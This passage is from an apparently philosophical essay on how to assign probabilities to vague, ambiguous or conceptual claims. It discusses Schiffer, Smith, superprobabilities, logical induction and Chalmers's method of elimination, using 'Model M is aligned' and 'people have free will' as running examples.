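Dietz raises a more technical objection to Field, who takes the shortfall from 1 to measure how strongly a person believes that a claim is indeterminate. Dietz shows that the shortfall measures something weaker, how far the person is from believing that the claim is determinate. These differ when it is unclear whether a case is borderline. Dietz constructs two claims for which Field's rule gives credence 0 to both the claim and its negation, so each has the largest possible shortfall. Yet the same rule gives a credence of 1 that the first is indeterminate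 and a credence of 0 that the second is. This couldn't happen if it were always determinate whether a claim is determinate, but Dietz finds that implausible for vague words. The objection doesn't affect "M is aligned", whose two readings are precise by stipulation, but it would affect any realistic version of the claim, in which "does what its operators ask" has borderline cases too.

### A second kind of partial belief

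The philosopher Stephen Schiffer leaves ordinary credence as it is and adds a separate attitude for borderline cases, which he calls vagueness-related partial belief. Ordinary partial belief expresses uncertainty, while this attitude expresses ambivalence, being pulled both ways without thinking that the truth determinately lies on one side. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, illustrates the difference with a line of soldiers marching past, each a little shorter than the one before. An onlooker gradually becomes less confident in calling them tall but doesn't suspect that there is some further fact about their tallness to discover. It also sounds wrong to say that the later men are less *likely* to be tall, although it makes sense to say that they are less likely to be over 5 feet 10.

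The two attitudes also seem to combine differently. MacFarlane illustrates this with two coins in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*. If two fair coins are about to be tossed, we should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails, and to degree 0.25 that both will happen. Suppose instead that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old. Someone who half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old doesn't seem irrational if she also half-believes the conjunction.

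Wright retells Schiffer's example of Tom Cruise losing his hairs one at a time, and adds that he gains a little fat with each hair lost. At some point he is borderline bald and borderline fat. An observer who gives 0.6 to "he weighs more than 220 pounds" and 0.6 to "he has fewer than 7,000 hairs" should give only 0.36 to both together, if the two are independent. But an observer who is hesitantly inclined to call him fat, and just as inclined to call him bald, can be equally inclined to call him both. Wright says these attitudes need not "multiply down". Schiffer takes the rules for them from a logic with many truth values, in which "A and B" gets the lower of the two numbers, "A or B" gets the higher, and "not A" gets 1 minus the number for A.

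We can apply this to M with a calculation of Schiffer's that MacFarlane reproduces. We ask how strongly the person would believe the claim if she knew which possibility held, and weight each answer by her credence in that possibility. She would fully believe the claim, in the ordinary way, if she knew that M did as asked everywhere, and fully disbelieve it if she knew that M failed even in tested situations. Suppose that in the split case she would be evenly torn between believing and disbelieving it.

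| Attitude | "M is aligned" | "M is not aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary partial belief | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Vagueness-related partial belief | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The four numbers add up to 1, as Schiffer requires, and they keep apart the two kinds of hesitation that an average mixes.

The split case may not call for this attitude at all. Schiffer considers an invented word, "schmadult", whose definition includes people in their mid-twenties, excludes people under seventeen and leaves the case of nineteen-year-olds unsettled. He suggests that, if asked whether a nineteen-year-old is a schmadult, we might feel no ambivalence and just have an ordinary belief that neither answer is true. "Aligned" in the split case is more like "schmadult" than "bald", since it has two exact readings and no gradual range between them. Wright disagrees about "schmadult". A person inclined to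 any partial belief about it would not multiply her degrees of belief together in that case either, so Wright thinks the attitude applies to a wider class of unclear cases than vague ones.

The rules can require us to give some belief to a claim that is false on every reading. MacFarlane imagines two borderline tall men, Tek and the slightly shorter Tim. Suppose we believe "Tek is tall" to degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" then also gets 0.5. Because two claims joined by "and" get the lower of their two degrees, we have to believe both "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" to degree 0.4. But the second is false wherever we draw the line for "tall", because Tek is the taller man.

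MacFarlane also found that Schiffer's rules can contradict each other. The four numbers for any claim in a table like the one above should add up to 1. MacFarlane uses Schiffer's method to assign numbers to two unrelated claims, that Frank is bald and that Mary is tall, starting from someone's guesses about Frank's hairs and Mary's height. The numbers for each claim alone add up to 1. For "Frank is bald and Mary is tall", Schiffer's rules give 0.06 and 0.44 for ordinary belief in the conjunction and its negation, and 0.26 and 0.21 for the other kind of belief, which add up to only 0.97. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two dimensions of partial belief compelling, and regards the theory as unfinished.

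Wright's deeper objection is to Schiffer's use of this attitude to explain what a borderline case is. For Schiffer, it is roughly a case about which a well-placed person could have this kind of partial belief because of the concept involved. Wright answers with a dilemma. If our concept of baldness makes us ambivalent about whether Tom is bald, then some feature of the concept explains the ambivalence, which is only an effect of vagueness. If the concept doesn't make us ambivalent, then the attitude could arise about any claim. A neurological disorder might produce it about whether it will snow tomorrow, but that wouldn't make snow a borderline case. Someone who only wants to record her attitude to "M is aligned" can ignore this dilemma. But she can't use her ambivalence as evidence that the claim lacks an answer, because she might be just as torn over a claim whose meaning she had failed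 to work out.

### Expected degree of truth

Adding up the first column of that table gives 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65, and the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith thinks that a person's credence should indeed be a single number of this kind. Like Ngo, Smith holds that truth comes in degrees. Credence in a claim is then its expected degree of truth: for each possibility, multiply its probability by the degree to which the claim would be true in it, and add up the results. If the claim is half true in the split case, this gives

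0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.65.

Averaging with equal weights also gave 0.65, but there the second 0.5 was the probability that the narrow reading was the right one. For Smith, the second 0.5 is how close M comes to being aligned, which depends on M. Two models can both be split cases, but one that fails in one untested situation out of a thousand comes closer than one that fails in nearly all of them. Anyone who applied Smith's rule seriously would therefore have to divide the split case further, and the total would stay at 0.65 only by luck.

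Smith argues for a single number by treating a credence as the strength of a person's tendency to act as if something is true. Suppose we are unsure how Fido will behave, and "dangerous" is also vague. When Fido barks, we do one particular thing, since we can't both back away slowly and run away screaming. Smith says our tendency to act as if Fido is dangerous can have only one strength at a time, whatever mixture of uncertainty and vagueness lies behind it.

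Keefe denies that an action has to come from a single tendency with a single strength. Someone choosing a basketball player may well favour the taller of two borderline tall candidates. But someone who wants coffee may have no desire for a drink on the border between coffee and tea, and may not want it more as it gets closer to coffee. Smith could reply that this person wants something that is *definitely* coffee. Keefe points out that other people's willingness to drink it will fall faster or slower across the borderline cases, matching neither "is coffee" nor "is definitely coffee", and that these patterns can be rational too. M's buyers would vary in the same way. One company might accept a model that is nearly aligned, while another might reject it over a single failure in an untested situation.

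Keefe also objects that Smith's formula uses the actual degree of truth of a claim where it should use the person's own opinion. In one example, Bob calls people tall more readily than Cam does. Both can see Tek and know his exact height, so neither is uncertain about anything except the word "tall". Smith's formula gives them the same credence in "Tek is tall", equal to its actual degree of truth, although Bob is more inclined to agree with it. The formula could instead use each person's own estimate of the degree of truth, but Keefe doubts that people have such precise estimates. With ordinary uncertainty, we can discover small differences in credence by offering bets, but Smith himself advises against betting on claims that may be borderline. The alternative is to ask people to choose between borderline cases, and Keefe questions what we would learn by asking someone who wanted a red ball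 or a big rabbit whether they would prefer this reddish ball or that biggish rabbit.

*Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* (2025) gives another argument against the single number. It describes two rational people who have the same preferences and combined credence but make different decisions. The people who all said 0.65 about M for different reasons suggest how this might happen. Someone unsure only about M has a reason to try it on a new task, while someone who is certain that M is a split case, and judges the claim to be true to degree 0.65, already knows that M won't do as asked everywhere.

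Compound sentences cause a further problem. On Smith's theory, as in Schiffer's rules, "A or B" is as true as its truer part, and "A and B" is as true as its less true part. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a review of Smith's book on vagueness, points out that someone who knows that A is half true must then give 0.5 to both "A or not A" and "A and not A". In the example, the person's credence that M is aligned or not aligned is 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.75, and her credence that M is both aligned and not aligned is 0.25. Williams finds it implausible that a contradiction could deserve any credence. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, make the same point with an example from Williamson. As a man drifts off, there is a moment when "he is awake" and "he is asleep" are equally true. "He is awake and he is asleep" would then be as true as each part, although being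 awake excludes being asleep.

Not everyone counts this against degrees. A speaker at the AAP conference in July 2026 argued that classical probabilities suit borderline contradictions badly, such as "he is tall and he isn't tall", and proposed a non-classical kind of probability for them. A contradiction about M can sound acceptable for a simpler reason, which is that "aligned" may have one meaning in the first half of the sentence and another in the second.

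Williams recommends keeping degrees of truth but measuring them by how many of the ways of making a sentence precise make it true. Iacona and Iaquinto work out a version in which some of those ways can count for more than others, and prove that the resulting numbers obey all the usual laws of probability. With equal weights, "M is aligned" is again true to degree 0.5 in the split case, but "M is aligned or M is not aligned" is true to degree 1, because every reading makes it true, and the contradiction is true to degree 0. If she then takes expectations as Smith does, she gets 0.65 for the claim and, for every longer sentence, exactly what averaging would give. The weights measure how well each reading fits the use of the words, so they no longer have to be guesses about which reading is right. Something still has to supply them, and if usage doesn't favour either reading, equal weights are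 a convention.

Keefe concludes that we should stop looking for a rule. When people recognise a borderline case, they say that they don't know, or that the person neither is nor isn't tall, or that the person is "tall-ish". They sometimes have a fairly exact degree of belief but often don't, and Keefe sees no reason why a theory of what words mean should provide one.

### One probability for each reading

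A person who has no way to choose weights can report 0.4 for the wide reading and 0.9 for the narrow one without combining them. Her attitude to the bare sentence is then the set {0.4, 0.9}. One theory of this kind, called superprobabilities, holds that the proper attitude to a vague sentence is the set of ordinary probabilities it has across all the ways of making it precise.

This answer has the great advantage of requiring no change to logic or probability theory. Each member of the set is an ordinary probability for a definite proposition. "M is not aligned" has a probability of 0.6 on the wide reading and 0.1 on the narrow one, and "M is aligned or M is not aligned" has a probability of 1 on both. The answer also distinguishes ambivalence from uncertainty. Suppose she learns for certain that M is a split case, so she has nothing left to find out about M.

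| Answer | "M is aligned" | "M is not aligned" | "M is aligned or M is not aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Schiffer | 0.5, as ambivalence | 0.5, as ambivalence | 0.5, as ambivalence |
| Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One probability per reading | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | {1} |

Someone waiting for a fair coin to land has the set of credences {0.5} for heads, while someone who knows that a claim is false on one reading and true on the other has {0, 1}.

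Which row a person prefers depends largely on the logic she accepts for unclear language. In *Vague Chance?*, Bradley makes the same point about physical chances, which don't involve anyone's state of mind. An urn holds seventy marbles, of which ten are blue, twenty green and forty yellow, so the chance of drawing a blue one seems to be one in seven. But the marbles come in a range of hues, and "blue" is vague. Bradley argues that whether such chances obey the laws of probability depends on one's view of the logic of vagueness.

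In the example, the set contains the same information as Field's two numbers. Field mentions that one could report a person's belief as the interval from Q(A) to 1 − Q(not A), which here runs from 0.4 to 0.9. The ends match the set because the wide reading entails the narrow one. When neither reading entails the other, the ends no longer match. Suppose we know that one of two boulders has more mass and the other more weight, but have no idea which is which. "The first boulder is heavier", in the old sense, has a probability of 0.5 on either reading, so the set is {0.5}, the same as for a fair coin landing heads. But we know that the claim is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is certain to be indeterminate, and Field's rule gives 0 to both the claim and its negation. The set can therefore be the same for an ambiguous claim as for an unambiguous one. To distinguish them, we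 would also have to report how likely it is that the readings differ in truth value.

Sets of probabilities have another, more familiar use, which is easy to confuse with this one. Philosophers speak of imprecise credence when a claim is clear but a person's evidence or state of mind doesn't seem to support an exact number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident we should be that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If we say 0.75, why not 0.75001? Mahtani, in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, contrasts a fair coin with the claim that her neighbour has at least one tin of sardines in her kitchen cupboard. We would name 0.5 as the fair betting rate for the coin every time, but for the sardines we might say 0.352 on a whim and could just as easily have said 0.353.

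The usual response is to represent the person by a set of probability functions. Mahtani explores the alternative that the word "credence" is itself vague. A person's resting heart rate is how fast her heart would beat if she were resting, but there are many ways to rest, and each gives a slightly different number. This doesn't mean she has no resting heart rate. Her rate is above 20 beats a minute and below 200 on any reasonable way of making the phrase exact, but it is indeterminate whether it is 75.047. Mahtani treats credence in the sardines in the same way, applying supervaluationism to the word "credence". Lyon (2017) also models credence as vague, by combining a precise model with an imprecise one. Lyon uses the combination to suggest how to improve the accuracy of credences pooled from several people, and gives some empirical results in support.

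In all these cases the person's opinion is vague, while "there is a tin of sardines in the cupboard" is as clear as such sentences get. "M is aligned" is an unclear sentence, but the person in the example has an exact credence in each reading. Her set contains only those two numbers, so she does not regard 0.65 as a possible answer that she can't pin down. Opening the cupboard shrinks the imprecise credence about sardines to 0 or 1, whereas learning everything about M may move her two credences further apart, from {0.4, 0.9} to {0, 1}. A real person could have both problems at once, with a credence of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the wide reading and 0.85 to 0.95 in the narrow one. Merging these into "between 0.3 and 0.95" would make an unclear question look like limited evidence.

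The best-known objection to sets, which applies to both kinds, is that they can permit someone to turn down a sure profit. Suppose a seller offers the person in the example a $100 ticket on "M is aligned" for $60 and, afterwards, a $100 ticket on "M is not aligned" for $30. The seller will apply the same reading to both tickets, but the buyer has no idea which. On the narrow reading the tickets are worth $90 and $10 to her, so she should buy only the first. On the wide reading they are worth $40 and $60, so she should buy only the second. If she may do whatever is sensible on at least one reading, she may refuse both tickets in turn. But together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100, so she would be giving up a sure profit of $10. Elga concludes in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that a rational person's credences must be precise.

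Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, replies that Elga's argument fails if we understand imprecise credence as a case of vagueness. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* develops a rule along these lines. An act is determinately permissible if every probability function in the set permits it, and determinately impermissible if none does. If only some do, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible. Under this rule, it is indeterminate whether the person may refuse the first ticket, and likewise the second. But neither reading permits refusing both, so refusing both is determinately wrong, even though it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. The rule gives the right verdict on the pair of tickets, but it gives her no guidance if only the first is on offer.

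She also has to decide which readings to include in the set. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* argues that sets of probabilities can still represent a person's beliefs too precisely, much as it can be unclear which cases are borderline. A set has exact members, and we may be no more able to say which ones belong than we were to choose a single number. For "Model M is aligned", someone could propose a third reading, on which M must do what its operators would want after reflection and not only what they ask. If usage neither clearly allows nor clearly rules out this reading, it is unclear whether her set has two members or three. Before Newton, nobody could have written down the two readings of "heavier than", so a careful speaker of the time would have reported a single number.

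## What a probability means for a thesis that no event will settle

"People have free will" is a conceptual thesis, meaning that its truth depends more on definitions and reasoning than on any future event. Suppose Nora says she is 70% sure of it. No forecasting site can score her, because no outcome will settle the thesis, so we need another way to explain what her 70% means.

Three kinds of doubt could lie behind it. Nora may lack facts. For example, she may not know whether determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. She may have unfinished reasoning to do, such as working out whether a choice that nothing determined would be the chooser's own or just luck. And the meaning of "free will" may be open. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, considers two definitions:

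- **Weak reading:** free will is the ability to do what one wants.
- **Strong reading:** free will is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices.

Some invented numbers show how the three doubts can combine. Nora is certain that people have free will on the weak reading. On the strong reading, she thinks they have it only if determinism is false, which she gives 0.5, and if an undetermined choice can be the chooser's own, which she gives 0.8. If the two questions are independent, her credence in the strong reading is 0.4. With equal weights on the readings, the averaging rule gives

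0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

She could then remove one doubt at a time.

| What Nora finds out | Her probability on one answer | Her probability on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: is determinism true? | 0.5 if it is | 0.9 if it isn't |
| Reasoning: can an undetermined choice be the chooser's own? | 0.75 if it can | 0.5 if it can't |
| Meaning: which reading is right? | 1 if the weak one | 0.4 if the strong one |

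Probability theory handles the missing facts in the usual way. Both of the other rows cause trouble.

### Unfinished reasoning

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates missing facts from unfinished reasoning with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and then only looking at the coin will help. Or we may be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we haven't done the calculation. In that case we can find out by reasoning alone.

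Standard probability theory doesn't allow the second kind of doubt. A truth of logic or mathematics holds in every possibility, so it must get probability 1. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is true, Nora must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, she must give it 0. A credence of 0.1 breaks the rules either way, although it seems sensible for someone who hasn't done the calculation.

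The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can sell Nora a ticket that loses in every possible situation, but this shows only that the bookmaker knows some mathematics that she doesn't. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, finds it absurd to call this ignorance irrational. Not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no worse than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

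Garber shows that the problem also arises in ordinary science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by pointing out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Under the usual rule for learning from evidence, a fact that someone is already certain of can't raise the probability of anything. Garber argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered a logical relation between the theory and the old fact. A perfect reasoner would have seen that relation as soon as the theory was written down.

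The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed an early fix in 1967. He relaxed the rule that B must be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, so that it applies only once the person has established the implication. Nora may then give the digit a probability of 0.1 until she calculates it. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't determine what her credence should be before she has a proof. Garber objects that proposals tying coherence to what a person knows about logic keep little of the mathematics that made probability useful.

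Garber's own repair keeps all of that mathematics but applies it to a smaller set of sentences. He gives up the idea of one complete language for science and lists only the sentences that matter to the problem at hand. "A entails B" can be one of them, and the probability function treats it as a single unit with no inner structure. The possibilities are then all the ways of marking the listed units true or false, including ways that a logician would recognise as impossible. Since "A entails B" is false in some of these, it can have a probability below 1. Garber adds one condition so that the sentence behaves like a statement about entailment:

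P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

Nora must give zero credence to the case in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. If she gives 0.6 to A and 0.5 to "A entails B", and treats the two as independent, she must give B at least 0.3. Garber proves that under this condition every such entailment sentence can still have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. Someone who then proves that A entails B can update on that result as on any other new information. But Garber's method doesn't provide the starting probabilities.

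Logical induction goes further, because it also restricts which probabilities a reasoner may have before the proof arrives. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which each sentence of a formal language has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, which change daily as a slow process proves theorems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) requires, roughly, that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time and risking only a finite amount can earn unlimited profits from these prices. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This criterion lets traders make limited profits, whereas the old betting argument required that nobody could beat the reasoner at all, which only someone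 who knew all of logic could achieve.

This condition implies that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, provided that no efficient method can predict the digits. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could profit steadily by selling shares. Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences before anyone proves either one. For example, if two claims about a program's output can't both be true, their prices will eventually add up to no more than $1, even if the program is too slow to run. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the condition, but they call it impractical. It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

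Prices in logical induction are probabilities of truth. A market that paid out only when someone proved a sentence would estimate the chance of a proof. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, explain how logical induction avoids this. It values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Once someone has proved "P or Q", a trader with one share in P and one in Q counts as holding at least $1, even if nobody ever proves P or Q individually. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also stress that the method depends on a particular formal theory to supply the theorems and doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic.

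Nora's question about undetermined choices lies well outside formal logic, and no one will ever prove "an undetermined choice can be the chooser's own" from an agreed set of axioms. These repairs mean she can reasonably have a credence of 0.8 in a claim that reasoning alone might settle, but they give her no way to check that 0.8 is the right number.

### Verbal disputes and the method of elimination

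More facts and better reasoning would not remove Nora's doubt in the last row of the table. Philosophers have studied this kind of doubt mainly through arguments between people. In William James's example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but never from its front to its side and then behind it. People who agree on all this can only be arguing about the words "go round".

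Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. On this definition, the parties can have the same proposition in mind. Both might intend "go round" in whatever sense English speakers generally give it. One of them would then be wrong, but the argument would be as pointless as if they had meant different things. Two epistemicists who know a man's exact height and argue over whether he is tall are also having a verbal dispute, even if "tall" has a hidden boundary.

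Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. James's group agreed on how the squirrel moved and disputed only the wording, but two people who disagree about which way it moved are having a factual dispute over the same sentence. We therefore can't classify a claim as verbal or factual without knowing what the people judging it already agree on.

Chalmers's test is the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence without them that they still disagree about. The new disagreement has to be part of the old one. As a rough check, if they came to agree that the new sentence was true, they should also agree that the original was true, and likewise for false. If they find such a sentence, the original dispute had some substance, and they can argue about the new sentence instead. Otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.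 If the new sentence contains another suspicious word, they can ban that word too and repeat the test.

Chalmers applies this to the dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism. Suppose a compatibilist gives "free will is compatible with determinism" a probability of 0.95 and an incompatibilist gives it 0.05. If we ban the term "free will" and ask them about two definitions of it instead, they may agree, both giving 0.95 to "the ability to do what one wants is compatible with determinism" and 0.05 to "the ability to ultimately originate one's choices is compatible with determinism".

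The definitions may not have brought out every disagreement, so we also ask what each of them thinks follows from free will, such as moral responsibility. The incompatibilist may say that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything, and the compatibilist may deny it. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson disagreed in this way. Such a dispute is substantive, although one might want to repeat the test on "moral responsibility". But the two may also agree here. Both may accept that people in a deterministic world can have some responsibility, but not the kind that would make a wrongdoer deserve punishment for its own sake. They would then differ only over how much responsibility the words "free will" require. Chalmers thinks this might describe J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, who took opposite sides on free will.

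One person can use the method alone. If Nora stops using "free will", her 0.7 splits into a credence of 1 in "people can do what they want" and 0.4 in "people ultimately originate their choices". That leaves only the weight of 0.5 she put on each reading. She may feel that this weight still measures her doubt about something important, which is which of the two abilities free will *really* is.

Chalmers replies that this remaining question is only about how people use the words, or which concept they have in mind, and that linguists and psychologists can investigate it. He allows that the answer could matter in special cases, such as a prize that pays only if the man went round the squirrel. But then we could settle who wins just by settling what "go round" means. A dispute over the exact position of a particle is normally pointless too, but if the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended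 on that position, no study of usage would help. On this view, Nora's weights are credences about English if she means to follow common usage and common usage favours one reading. If neither condition holds, they may not be credences about anything.

### Words with nothing underneath

The test has an exception, which Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. A language might have "good" as its only moral word. If we banned that word, two speakers who disagreed about whether an act was good could not say what they disagreed about, but their dispute might still be genuine.

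Chalmers thinks that a few concepts are "bedrock", meaning that some disagreements involving them can't be restated in more basic terms. A follower of Kant and someone who judges acts by their consequences may agree on every non-moral fact about an act and still disagree about whether it is right. If we ban the word "right", they can argue about what people ought to do, but if we ban every moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Similarly, two people may agree on everything about the brains and behaviour of mice but disagree about whether mice are conscious. They can ask instead whether mice have experiences, or whether there is something it is like to be a mouse, but this hardly helps them resolve the disagreement. Chalmers's candidates for bedrock include some concepts of consciousness and obligation, existence, and perhaps a few concepts from logic and the description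 of space and time. "Free will" is probably not among them, though he notes that some philosophers would say it is.

If two people fall silent after we ban their word, either they had no real disagreement or they have reached a bedrock one, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. Chalmers admits he has no foolproof way to decide, and the answer often depends on the theories in dispute. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that once we know how a creature's mind functions, any further question about its consciousness is empty. He would therefore conclude from the silence about mice that the argument was verbal, while Chalmers would hold that a substantial question remained.

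Suppose someone knows everything about how a mouse's brain works and still gives "mice are conscious" a probability of 0.7. If Chalmers is right, the 0.7 may be an ordinary credence in a single reading that nobody can put in simpler terms, and dividing it among definitions would be a mistake. If Dennett is right, the 0.7 can only express uncertainty about the word "conscious". Someone unsure which of them is right has a further doubt that no list of readings will capture.

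### Negotiating over a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think that many disputes about words are worth having. The usual view, which Cohnitz (2020) describes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, is that a merely verbal dispute should be declared over. In one of Plunkett and Sundell's examples, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili for a party. Both have tasted it and agree about how hot it is, but Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. Each may be right by their own standard for "spicy". They are still in conflict, because once everyone in the kitchen accepts that the chili is spicy, Callie will find it hard to add more spice. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute in which people use a word in competing ways to press for their own usage.

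They distinguish this from sharing information about how a word is used. A newcomer at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and someone points at the physicist Richard Feynman and says, "Feynman is tall." If a third person objects, one of the two who disagree may be wrong about local usage. The cooks in the kitchen, by contrast, could not be wrong about the standard for "spicy" until they had settled on one. In *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Sundell and Plunkett extend the analysis to many other areas, including debates within philosophy.

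"Model M is aligned" could easily give rise to such a negotiation. Suppose two engineers both know that M does as asked only in tested situations. If they apply the method of elimination, they will find no disagreement about M. But they still have good reason to argue about whether to call M aligned, because their company sells only models that it calls aligned.

Chalmers is closer to this view than he first appears. He accepts that people can have good reasons to prefer one use of a word, and he treats the astronomers' dispute over whether Pluto is a planet as an argument of this kind. Free will is another of his examples. Someone who finds the term useful for judging people's actions might prefer the weak reading, so that we can keep saying people have free will, while someone who thinks the term encourages vengeful punishment might prefer the strong reading, so that we can deny it. He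 agrees with Plunkett and Sundell that the parties to such a dispute need not differ over the facts. But Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right at least about punishment, since two people could use "free will" in the same way and still disagree about what wrongdoers deserve.

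Now suppose that Nora's 0.7 is her credence in "people should use 'free will' in the weak sense". This may not be a credence in anything. For Plunkett and Sundell, people disagree only if the things they accept place incompatible demands on them, but those things can be plans or preferences as well as propositions. Oscar's plan to call the chili spicy conflicts with Callie's plan not to, yet neither plan is true or false. If Nora has only a plan, no ticket could pay out on its being true, but her 0.7 might express how strongly she favours it or how likely she is to stick to it.

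Adding a purpose turns the plan into an ordinary proposition. "If people used 'free will' only in the strong sense, fewer of them would support vengeful punishment" is a prediction that surveys or experiments could test. A plain "should" with no purpose attached is harder. If claims about what people ought to do are true or false, Nora's credence has an object, although nobody may be able to say what it is without using "ought" or a synonym. If such claims only express attitudes, her credence has no object, at least in the ordinary sense. Either way, her credence is not a credence that people have free will. She could be only 70% sure that the weak reading is the better one to adopt while being certain that, on that reading, people have free will.

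### A forecast of one's own verdict

A person can give her number a definite meaning by treating it as the probability of a particular verdict. Under one proposal, Nora's 0.7 is her probability that she would accept "people have free will" after thinking about it for a very long time.

Treating a probability as a forecast of one's eventual verdict works best for unfinished reasoning. If Nora spent long enough on the 87,653rd digit of π, and checked her work, her verdict would almost certainly be correct. Her credence that she would conclude the digit is 7 should therefore be nearly the same as her credence that it is 7. "Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, offers some support by proving that reasoners who meet its criterion learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones.

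Even so, the probability of a favourable verdict can differ from the credence it is meant to explain. Suppose Nora's credence is now 0.7, and she thinks long reflection has an 80% chance of moving it to 0.8 and a 20% chance of moving it to 0.3. Her expected later credence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, the same as her current one. But if she would say "yes" whenever her credence was above one half, the probability that she will say "yes" is 0.8. If she were certain that her credence would stay at 0.7, that probability would be 1. Anyone defending the proposal therefore has to say whether she is forecasting a verdict or a later credence.

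An appeal to what she would say after long reflection also has to specify what she will know by then. Reflection alone won't tell her whether determinism is true, so she has to imagine either being given all the relevant facts or deciding without them. Choosing a reading of the thesis is a harder problem. Her later self may pick the weak reading because it has become more useful to her, or because she happened to read the compatibilists first. If different orders of reading would lead her to different verdicts, there is no single answer to what she would say after long reflection, and the original problem returns.

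More time does not always bring a verdict closer to the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example from arithmetic, the false claim that some number is at least as large as every number. If we examine only the numbers up to 100, the claim holds, because 100 is at least as large as all of them. It also holds for the numbers up to a million, and it passes every check of this kind, however long we continue.

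Nobody can score Nora's forecast against a verdict she won't live long enough to reach. She could instead forecast what she will say on a fixed date, but she controls that answer, so she could get a perfect score by assigning a probability of 1 to "yes" and then saying "yes".

### A forecast of what a panel would say

The other proposal is to let a panel decide. Nora names the panel, a date and a voting rule, and her number is the probability that the panel will accept the thesis. Because the vote will settle that question, a bet on it can pay out and Nora's forecast can be graded with a proper scoring rule.

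The probability depends on the details of the rule. Suppose that each of five members has a 70% chance of saying "yes", independently of the others. The expected share of "yes" votes is 0.7, but the probability of a majority is about 0.84. If the members always vote alike, the probability of a majority is 0.7. Two people who give each member the same chance of saying "yes" could therefore give different forecasts of a majority if they disagree about how much the members will influence one another.

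A larger change is that Nora now has to predict how people will judge the thesis. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh observe that prediction markets on questions with no fixed way of settling them often predict whether someone will prove a claim, not whether it is true. The same can happen when a panel decides. Suppose Nora expects the members to adopt the strong reading and to reject the thesis unless physicists have shown by the date of the vote that determinism is false, which she thinks unlikely. She might forecast 0.1 although her credence in the strong reading is still 0.4, so we would misrepresent her if we reported the 0.1 as doubt about free will.

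The substitution does less harm when the panel has authority over the word. Chalmers imagines people who agree that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means. Once they know every relevant fact about Pluto, forecasting the president's ruling is the same as forecasting whether "Pluto is a planet" will be true in their agreed sense. Nobody has that authority over "free will", but a company could write a contract that lets a named panel decide which reading of "aligned" applies to M.

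## What disputed and annulled forecasting questions show

Forecasting sites already do what a panel would do for Nora's thesis. Someone checks a sentence written months earlier against what has happened since and declares it true or false. That decision determines scores on some sites and payouts on others. The sites' records include many cases where people had read the same sentence but turned out to be forecasting different things.

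### How a question gets its answer

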